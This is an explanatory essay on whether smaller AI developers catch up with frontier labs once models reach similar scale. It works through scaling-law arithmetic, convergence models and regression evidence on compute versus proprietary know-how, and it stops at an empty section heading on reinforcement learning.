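# Whether AI developers compete on more equal terms once frontier models reach similar scale

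## What it means for models to be of similar scale

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text, and by doing this repeatedly it can answer questions, write software and carry on conversations. Developers build one by feeding a neural network a vast amount of text and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its predictions improve. For years, developers could reliably make better models by making them bigger, with more internal numbers, more text and more computing power, which favoured companies that could pay for this. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars.

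Many people therefore expect that once the leading companies stop making their models bigger, smaller developers will reach the same size and compete with them on more equal terms. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) applied this reasoning to Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had come to think that the gains from bigger models had plateaued. His new company, Safe Superintelligence, had less money and computing power than its rivals, and Booth observed that a breakdown in scaling would "conveniently help level the playing field".

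An early source of the idea is a remark by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at an MIT event in April 2023. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, quoted him as seeing "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". Altman argued that capability matters more than the number of parameters, so a smaller model, or several working together, would do just as well if it delivered the same capability. Meyer suspected that cost also played a part, since training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, had reportedly cost $100 million. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO sees end of an era in number of parameters* adds that Altman compared parameter count to the clock speed of computer chips, which chipmakers once raced to raise but which is now almost irrelevant in smartphones, even though their chips are much more powerful. Altman was talking about how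 to improve models, not about who could catch up, and Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that developers were still training larger ones.

The expectation breaks into four steps:

1. The largest models stop growing.
2. Other developers build models of the same size.
3. Models of equal size are equally capable.
4. Developers with equally capable models compete more closely in the market.

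Whether the largest models have stopped growing depends on the measure. The market intelligence firm Omdia estimates that the parameter counts of frontier models (those among the most capable at a given time) have grown by only about 5 per cent a year since 2021, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026). *Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, shows that the computation used to train frontier language models is growing fivefold a year. Even if the leading developers stopped building larger models, developers with less money or computing power might still be unable to train models that large.

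Models of equal size may not be equally capable either. In the model of competition in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), developers' capabilities do not necessarily converge, because their accumulated investments may diverge or their production functions (how much capability they get from given inputs) may still differ at large scale. In that model, a lagging capability is more likely to catch up when it has more to gain from further investment, competition rewards the gain more, and the cost of investing rises more slowly.

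Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported some critics' view that a slowdown among the largest companies could make competition less equal by consolidating those companies' power just as many others are trying to catch up. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that capabilities will converge even if models do not reach similar scale because some companies keep scaling exponentially faster than the rest.

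### Parameters, tokens and training compute

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "scale", which can mean the number of parameters in a model or the amount of computation used to train it.

Parameters are the internal numbers that a model learns, mostly the strengths of connections between the nodes of its network. A dense model uses all of its parameters to process every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into blocks and sends each piece of text through only a few of them, so the parameters it uses for any one piece, called active parameters, are a small part of the total. According to *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, while GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, has 753 billion and roughly 40 billion. Both models come from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's is more than twice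 as large by total parameters but only about a fifth larger by active parameters. Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and active parameters determine how much arithmetic each piece of text takes.

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that the developer spends on training, and a standard approximation for it is

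C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. To predict one token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which makes another four. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, compared the approximation with a detailed count for six dense models, and the detailed count came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times the approximate one.

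Training compute depends on the product of parameter count and training tokens, so models with the same number of parameters can differ in compute. Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a model of the same size on 14 trillion tokens takes ten times as much, about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Erdil (2024) points out in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that training compute rose between Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, although the size stayed the same.

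Models can also match in compute and differ in size. The first model in the example, with 1.4 trillion training tokens, is Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with about the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, four times as many as Chinchilla, but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it averaged 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

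### The scaling law

Researchers usually compare training runs by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For each token, one takes the probability that the model had given to the token that in fact came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

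L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^β is the loss added because the model learns from a limited sample of text in a limited number of steps. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

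The small exponents mean steeply diminishing returns. Doubling the parameters removes about 21 per cent of the parameter penalty, doubling the tokens removes about 18 per cent of the data penalty, and neither changes E. The formula gives the following results for the models in the example.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.99 |
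| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.94 |
| Hypothetical model | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.86 |

A loss of 1.94 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 6.9 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.86 to a choice among 6.4. The ideal predictor would still face a choice among 5.4. Ten times the compute, at equal size, therefore moves the model roughly a third of the way from Chinchilla to the ideal. More text alone could not close the whole gap, because the parameter penalty keeps any model of 70 billion parameters above a loss of about 1.77. How much a difference of 0.08 in loss affects what a model can do is contested.

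The last row of the table needs some caution, because fourteen trillion tokens is far more than any of the models used to fit the formula were trained on, and the formula extrapolates badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used for fitting, and its errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

The constants also describe one family of models trained with one recipe. A developer with better algorithms or cleaner text can reach a lower loss with the same N and D. Researchers account for this by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. Two developers can therefore match each other in parameter count, training tokens and FLOP and still produce unequal models.

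The formula also helps explain why developers choose the model sizes they do. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the best way to use a larger training budget is to increase parameters and tokens in about equal proportion, and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a given training budget. The ratio ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer with many users may do better to "overtrain" a smaller model, using far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because each later use of the model is then cheaper. A model's size therefore depends partly on what its developer expects to spend on serving it, and a leader and a follower could choose the same size with very different training budgets.

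### Reinforcement learning and inference

Scaling laws of this kind describe pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then refine the model in post-training, an important part of which is reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and the training procedure rewards good results and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, software can check the results automatically. The model has to write out a solution on each attempt, which adds computation without adding parameters. The formula 6ND omits this computation when D counts only pretraining tokens.

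Developers disclose little about how much compute they now use for post-training. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his belief that companies now use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, which he said he based on "what people say on Twitter". There is stronger evidence for a general shift toward post-training. Bengio and colleagues find that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, although additional pretraining compute continues to help.

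Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. It comes to about two operations per active parameter for each token, because the parameters are no longer being adjusted. A dense model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token, or slightly more when the text is long. Reasoning models multiply the compute per answer by writing out intermediate steps first. If a model produces ten reasoning tokens for each token the user sees, a ratio Erdil uses as an illustration, each visible token takes eleven times as much compute.

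The extra steps can improve the answers a good deal. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results for a model named s1, whose scores on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions rose substantially as it used more computation per answer. Two developers could therefore get different performance from the same model because one can afford more computation per answer.

A developer has to divide its computing power among training models, running experiments and serving customers. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that much of the computing power of Safe Superintelligence's rivals goes to inference and product work, so the gap in what remains for research is smaller than the company's funding suggests. It had raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals. Patel objected that, by public estimates, companies like OpenAI spend $5 billion to $6 billion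 a year on experiments alone. Sutskever did not dispute the figure but answered that such spending is spread over many separate projects. Even if so, he had also granted that compute becomes one of the big differentiators when everyone works within the same paradigm, as developers of similar models at similar scale do.

### Open weights and distillation

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so other developers can run it on their own machines and adapt it. A follower that starts from such a model can have a model of that size without paying for the pretraining.

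Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, "teacher" model. Some researchers have produced highly capable students from as few as 1,000 examples, and the teacher can be a closed model. A student may therefore be much better than one would expect from its own training compute. Bengio and colleagues conclude that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it requires an existing teacher, but that it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities to other developers.

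## The case that smaller developers close the gap

In the most fully worked-out argument for convergence, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT assume that a leader keeps increasing its spending exponentially while a follower spends the same amount every year. "Scale" in this argument means effective training compute.

The argument is that smaller developers close the gap because compute brings diminishing returns, and a fixed sum of money buys more effective compute every year as chips and algorithms improve. The leader spends increasing amounts on shrinking gains, while the follower still makes large gains on a constant budget.

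### How the gap rises and falls

The derivation starts from a formula for the lowest loss that a given amount of compute can reach:

L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

For a developer who always chooses the best combination of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 1.7 + 1070/C^0.154, where C is effective training compute in FLOP. This comes from minimising A/N^α + B/D^β while holding 6ND equal to C, which makes the exponent αβ/(α + β), or 0.154 with the Chinchilla constants. Even an ideal predictor would have a loss of 1.7, so developers can differ only in the rest, the avoidable loss. Ten times the compute removes 30 per cent of the avoidable loss, and halving the avoidable loss takes almost 90 times the compute.

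Gundlach and colleagues take three growth rates from earlier research:

- The computation that a dollar buys grows 1.4 times a year, or about twofold every two years.
- Better algorithms multiply the value of each operation by 2.8 a year, a doubling every eight months.
- The leader's spending grows 3.57 times a year. The compute used to train the largest models grew fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and dividing this by the hardware gain of 1.4 leaves the growth in spending.

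Hardware and algorithms improve for everyone, so the follower's effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year. The leader's grows 3.92 × 3.57 = 14 times a year. If both start with the same compute C₀, the difference in loss after t years is

Gap = 1070·C₀^(−0.155) × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

The follower's avoidable loss falls by 19 per cent a year and the leader's by 34 per cent. The leader pulls ahead at first, but it soon has little avoidable loss left to remove, while the follower still has plenty. The gap peaks at the moment when both losses are falling equally fast. Setting the derivative to zero gives

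t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

The starting compute does not appear in this second formula. It affects how large the gap becomes but not when it peaks.

### A worked example

Suppose both developers start with $1,000, which buys 10²⁰ FLOP at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Each developer's avoidable loss is then 1070 × 10^(−3.1), or 0.85, and its total loss is 2.55. The formula gives the following results.

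| Year | Leader's spending | Loss of fixed-budget model | Loss of leader's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 2.388 | 2.265 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.119 | 1.917 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.995 | 1.810 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.088 |
| 10, if the leader's spending stops growing at year 5 | $580,000 | 1.802 | 1.738 | 0.064 |

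By year 10 the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the follower, yet its advantage is less than half what it was when it spent 70 times as much. The follower's loss in year 10 is equivalent to choosing among 6.1 equally likely tokens, compared with 5.6 for the leader and 5.5 for the ideal predictor.

In the last row, both developers' effective compute grows 3.92 times a year from year 5 onward, so the gap shrinks by a steady 19 per cent a year and reaches 0.064 at year 10. The halt speeds convergence only modestly, because the gap would still reach 0.064 less than two years later if the leader's spending kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that a slowdown or a halt after five years changed little, because the leader already faced steep diminishing returns. The halt narrows the gap only by making the leader's model worse than it would otherwise have been. The follower's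 model has a loss of 1.802 at year 10 with or without it.

A halt in the leader's spending growth affects the follower's lag in years more than the difference in loss. While the leader's spending grows, the follower needs about 1.9 years to match each year of the leader's progress. It reaches the leader's year-5 loss in year 9.7 and the leader's year-10 loss in year 19.3, so its lag keeps growing even as the difference in loss shrinks. If the leader's spending stops growing at year 5, the lag stays at about 4.7 years. Customers who want a capability as soon as it exists may care more about this lag than about the loss.

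The same curve applies to larger, more realistic budgets than $1,000. Year 0 is the year in which the follower's budget was enough to train a frontier model, which for $1,000 was 2017. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost between $25,000 and $50,000 to train in 2019, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a developer with that budget would have been furthest behind in the early to mid-2020s. A follower that starts with 1,000 times as much compute as in the example is still furthest behind after 3.3 years, but the gap peaks at only about 0.07. It does better still if its spending also grows, even at a slower rate than the leader's. *AI* (2026), a plain-language brief on the research from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, suggests that the biggest advantages from huge training budgets may already have come.

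The timing is sensitive to the exponent. With an older scaling law's value of 0.057, the formula puts the peak at 9.1 years, which the paper gives as about ten. A follower would then fall further behind for most of a decade before it began to catch up.

### Running a model on a fixed budget

Most people who use AI never train a model, so Gundlach and colleagues also ask how good a model someone can run at a fixed price per token, such as one cent per million tokens. Scale here means the number of parameters, which largely determines how much a model costs to run.

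The gap closes much faster here. The calculation uses the slowest estimate of how quickly the price of a given level of performance has fallen, which is ninefold a year. It assumes that a fixed budget can therefore run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year. Compute-optimal training needs tokens in proportion to parameters, so training compute rises with the square of model size, and a model nine times larger takes 81 times the compute. Better training algorithms contribute a further factor of 2.8. The effective compute behind the model that the user can afford thus grows about 227-fold a year, against 14-fold for the leader. A user who could at first run only a model with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute would catch up in less than two years. After that, the user runs the leader's best model, and the gap stays at zero.

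The paper acknowledges some double counting, because better training is one reason running a model has become cheaper. This does not overturn the result, since even without the factor of 2.8, 81 is far more than 14. A more serious limit is that somebody must first train the large model and then sell it cheaply, publish its weights or let others distil it. The calculation concerns customers getting frontier capability at a low price. That helps a smaller developer compete only if the developer may run, adapt and sell such a model itself.

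Later price data support part of the calculation. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined token prices with the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. To separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, where competition among hosts keeps markups small. After subtracting hardware gains, they attributed about a threefold annual improvement to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which draws on these estimates, notes that this rate is close to the one measured for pretraining. The factors of 1.4 and 2.8 in the worked example therefore still look reasonable as averages.

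The cost of running the best models, however, rose between three- and eighteenfold a year as they became larger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, progress levelled off among models below a fixed cost. A spending cap made much less difference in competition mathematics, where a model costing $0.10 to test matched what a $1.00 model had achieved three months earlier. The same seemed true of software engineering, but the data covered only 19 models. Models run on a fixed budget thus kept pace in some fields and fell behind in others, whereas the fixed-budget calculation predicts rapid convergence overall.

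Long reasoning could also give the leader a new way to turn money into performance. Gundlach and colleagues adopt an earlier hypothesis that inference compute can replace training compute, so that doubling one and halving the other leaves performance unchanged. Under this hypothesis, a leader that increases both still faces the same diminishing returns. They acknowledge that inference compute may be qualitatively different.

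### Evidence from real models

Gundlach and colleagues checked their predictions against scores on MMLU-Pro, a later version of MMLU, and the result depended on how they defined a small model. When they compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the gap in scores shrank quickly. When they sorted models by parameter count, the gap seemed to be constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

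The comparison by parameter count does not refute the training model. Models with 7 billion parameters were last at the frontier around 2023, by the paper's estimate, so under the training model the gap should peak only around 2027. But parameter count is a poor stand-in for training compute, because developers now overtrain small models or distil them from larger ones. It is also public only for open models. In the price comparison, the gap was largest in 2023 and 2024, which does not fit the path that the training model predicts.

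Price is also an imperfect guide to which developers are catching up, because sellers can lower prices by accepting smaller profits, and leading developers sell cheap models too. A narrowing gap between cheap and expensive models is good evidence that customers can get more for their money, but weaker evidence that smaller developers are catching up.

### Does progress reach everyone?

In the training model, every developer benefits fully from better hardware and algorithms. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) call this a simplification, since a leader can keep some of its innovations secret. They argue that the result still holds in the long run unless shared progress stops altogether. However, slower shared progress can delay convergence by many years.

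Even algorithms that everyone knows about may help large developers more. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) re-examined an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or roughly 2.8 times more efficient each year. They trained small models with and without certain innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved little. The largest gains came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, and the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. They suggest that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress might be worth only a factor of 20, less than hardware contributed.

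A factor of 20 in ten years is about 1.35 a year. If the follower in the worked example gained only 1.35 a year from algorithms while the leader still gained 2.8, the gap would peak at 0.41 after 4.6 years, still be 0.30 at year 10, and not fall to 0.088 until about year 23. This is a harsh test, because the follower starts with 10,000 times more compute than the 10¹⁶ FLOP to which the low estimate applies, and the experiments themselves were small. Still, it shows that the optimistic timetable depends heavily on the follower's rate of algorithmic progress. The leader's extra money could both buy more compute and make each new algorithm more valuable.

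### Does loss capture what customers want?

Buyers care about how useful a model is, so the argument also needs a link between loss and usefulness. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve relating loss to scores on MMLU. On this measure, the leader and the follower start close together, move far apart and then converge. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer but peaks at a lower level. The peak is lower partly because no model in the sample scored above 80 per cent, which caps the predicted success rate on a five-step task at 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. Scores on any test with a maximum must also converge eventually, but scores on a measure without a ceiling need not.

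The authors also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. For a 5 per cent chance of error, the expected number of tokens is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. The observer would need about 13 tokens when the gap peaks in the worked example and 30 at year 10. The models do become harder to tell apart, as the authors say, but 30 tokens is only a sentence or two. People would need more text than an ideal observer, so the authors multiply the number by a slowdown factor.

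In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its base models, which have been through pretraining only, and this prompted debate about whether loss is a good measure of progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use loss to compare their models, because most of the intelligence in AI systems comes from learning to predict data. (Perplexity is another way of expressing loss.) Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, was struck by how well loss still correlates with perceived performance in practice.

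The same data contain a large exception. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

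In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and compared them with the reasoning models' scores on Epoch AI's index. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved. These gains are evidently not limited to the leading closed developers. But two developers whose base models have the same loss can no longer expect to have equally capable models, and a shrinking gap in loss could hide a growing gap in post-training.

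OpenAI's recent loss figures are also hard to reconcile with the model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, whereas the leader's loss in the worked example falls more slowly each year. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so its figures are not directly comparable with the example's. Mowshowitz also reports one researcher's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. If the acceleration is real, at least one of the model's growth rates is not constant. Followers would share in the faster progress if it came from methods that spread to them, but would fall further behind if OpenAI could keep its methods to itself.

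### The authors' own doubts

Gundlach and colleagues assume that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. In their account, models converge because this prediction requires a limited number of abilities, and those left to learn become rarer as models improve. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training text that models produce themselves) could remove this limit by letting models learn skills that no human text contains. The researchers are uncertain whether their theoretical model applies in such cases. Reinforcement learning is now an important part of how developers improve their models, so this uncertainty affects current systems as well as future ones.

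Two models can also have similar average losses but very different abilities. A model has to learn the rules of elementary arithmetic to predict the few tokens that depend on them. If one token in a thousand depends on these rules, and learning them lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0, the average loss falls by only 0.005. This difference in loss between a model that can do arithmetic and one that cannot is far smaller than the year-10 gap in the worked example.

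The last doubt concerns adversarial settings, in which one system tries to beat another. A competitor can search for situations that its opponent handles badly, and a small edge in performance can decide who wins. A player whose compute grows exponentially faster might therefore keep extending its lead over its rival. Diminishing returns may set in again once both players come close to perfect play, but only in games where perfect play exists and is within reach.

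## The case that leaders stay ahead at equal model size

Without adding parameters, a leader can still train its models on more text, put them through more reinforcement learning, and improve its data and algorithms. A follower that builds a model of equal size, measured in parameters, may therefore still trail the leader in training compute and know-how.

### Equal parameters, unequal training

The Chinchilla formula gives a sense of how large the remaining difference could be. Suppose a follower and a leader each train a dense model with 1 trillion parameters. The follower uses 20 trillion tokens, which is Chinchilla's ratio of 20 per parameter, and the leader uses 200 trillion. Both models have the same parameter penalty:

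406.4/(10¹²)^0.34 = 0.034

Their data penalties differ:

Follower: 410.7/(2 × 10¹³)^0.28 = 0.077

Leader: 410.7/(2 × 10¹⁴)^0.28 = 0.041

Adding the ideal predictor's loss of 1.69 gives total losses of 1.764 for the leader and 1.801 for the other developer, a gap of about 0.04. The leader has used ten times as much training compute, and its avoidable loss, the part above 1.69, is a third lower.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) | Predicted loss |
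|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.801 |
| Follower, with a smaller model | 360 billion | 56 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.796 |
| Follower, with unlimited parameters | Unlimited | 20 trillion | Unlimited | 1.767 |
| Leader | 1 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.764 |
| Leader, with a smaller model | 115 billion | 200 trillion | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.801 |

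The follower could not catch up by adding parameters, because even an infinitely large model trained on 20 trillion tokens would have a slightly higher loss than the leader's. With the same budget, the follower would get slightly better predictions by training a model about a third as large on more text. The leader could also use its text to train a 115-billion-parameter model that equals the follower's trillion-parameter model. That smaller model would need about a ninth of the computation per token, so the leader could offer the same quality at a much lower running cost.

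These numbers are only illustrative. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the constants to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, roughly a sixtieth of the size in the example. At this scale, the constants also imply that the best model for the leader's budget has almost exactly 1 trillion parameters and about 200 tokens per parameter, far more than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The formula also assumes that every token is fresh text of the same quality, so a leader that had to repeat text or add poor text to reach 200 trillion tokens would gain less.

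A gap of 0.04 is also fairly small. The same tenfold difference in tokens changed loss by 0.08 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it would change loss by only about 0.02 if both developers in the example had ten times as much text. So the diminishing returns that Gundlach and colleagues rely on apply to equal-size models too. But loss alone does not show whether the leader's advantage matters, because a skill such as elementary arithmetic might lower average loss by only 0.005, and the gap could then include seven such skills.

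### How much of the lead is compute?

Benchmark scores give a more direct answer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Thompson is also one of the authors of *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the main paper on the side of convergence. They wanted to know how far better models owe their scores to more training compute, to progress that every developer shares, or to methods that individual developers keep to themselves. They estimated this regression:

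ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute, calculated as 6ND. The term δ depends on the model's release period and captures shared progress. The term ν depends on the developer and captures its "secret sauce", which can include better data, fine-tuning and engineering. The term ε captures whatever is specific to the individual model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which accounts for scores moving less as they approach 0 or 100 per cent.

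At the estimated β of 0.79, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent, and a score of 80 per cent to about 90. The leader's tenfold advantage in the example could therefore be quite noticeable in practice, although this is not a direct test of equal-size models, because C rises in the same way whether a developer adds parameters or tokens. The returns also seem to be lower among larger models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the 61 larger models from major developers, the estimate dropped to 0.47, which would raise a score of 50 per cent to only 61.

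To see what drives progress at the frontier, the researchers compared the best models in the first and last periods of their data, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, an increase of 2.5 in the log-odds, while training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. That growth alone would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's methods added only 0.3. The term for the individual model subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 made relatively poor use of its compute by OpenAI's standards. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of the earlier model's performance and 88 per cent of the later one's, which the researchers summarise as 80 to 90 per cent.

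Know-how matters more below the frontier. A developer's methods make its compute 10^(ν/β) times as effective as that of the small developers that serve as the baseline. This multiplier is 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia. The largest advantages arise mostly among smaller models, where developers can repeat and refine their experiments.

The evidence that proprietary skill makes the companies most people would call leaders more efficient is surprisingly weak. The estimates put OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at roughly nine to thirteen times the efficiency of small developers, but the standard errors are nearly as large as the estimates, so the data are also compatible with no advantage. The estimate for 01.AI, a Chinese start-up, is about 23 times and is statistically significant, so proprietary skill is evidently not limited to the developers with the most money.

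Some of this apparent skill may also come from uncounted compute. The authors count access to a good teacher model as part of a developer's "secret sauce", but the 6ND estimate for a distilled student leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A developer with a very large model of its own can therefore appear remarkably efficient at making small ones.

Models from the same company also differ widely in efficiency. After allowing for compute, release period and developer, the researchers found that models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. They suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as possible reasons. With a gap that large, a follower's most efficient model could beat a leader's inefficient model of the same size, even if the leader had used ten times the compute.

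The study has several limits:

- Its main results rest on one benchmark. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, compute still accounted for about three quarters of frontier performance, but secret sauce mattered somewhat more and the spread between individual models rose to 186-fold.
- The data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because the authors could not measure the compute these use while answering. Adding the ten reasoning models they had excluded made frontier progress less dependent on training compute, which nevertheless remained the largest factor.
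- The compute figures for large closed models come from outside estimates. Compute remained dominant at the frontier when the authors dropped these models, but this removed many of the very models whose lead is in question.

The last limit has become more serious. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that pushed the frontier forward (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Mertens and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, the best model in their study. Some much more capable models from 2026 therefore needed less than a fortieth of the compute attributed to GPT-4.5. Either the estimate for GPT-4.5 is far too high, or Anthropic's training has become far more efficient, or both. A regression that ends in early 2025 probably understates how much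 know-how now matters at the frontier.

### What remains if compute stops growing

The results of Mertens and colleagues support arguments on both sides. If compute explains most of the lead at the frontier, a leader whose compute stops growing loses its main way of staying ahead. Developers that keep expanding their compute can then catch up, and any remaining lead depends on methods that rivals do not have.

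Their regression allows a rough calculation. If a follower's model scores 50 per cent, a leader with ten times the training compute and methods four times as efficient would score about 78 per cent. With equal compute but the same difference in methods, the leader would score about 62 per cent to the follower's 50, a lead of 12 points instead of 28. Equal parameter counts would not have this effect, because the leader could still train on more text. Halting the growth of everyone's compute would not either, because the leader would still have ten times as much.

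Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to dominate AI for long without better access to compute. They also expect that if compute growth slows, progress at the frontier will slow and depend more on better algorithms, which makes it important who has them. They found a 50-fold fall, over about two years, in the compute required by the smallest model from a major developer that could reach 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to this fall. In the training model of Gundlach and colleagues, both kinds of progress reach the follower, so this finding suggests that their timetable for convergence is too optimistic.

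Leading developers behave as though they have something worth hiding. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions are good evidence that Anthropic considers its know-how valuable to rivals, but they don't show how long such knowledge stays secret, since researchers change employers and competitors often discover the same things independently.

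Compute and know-how are also hard to separate over time, because developers use compute to find better methods. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports him as arguing that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. If Kaplan is right, a follower might be able to afford a final training run that matches the leader's in parameters and compute, but not the years of experiments that made that run so cheap. Those experiments would account for most of the leader's spending.

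### Gains from reinforcement learning

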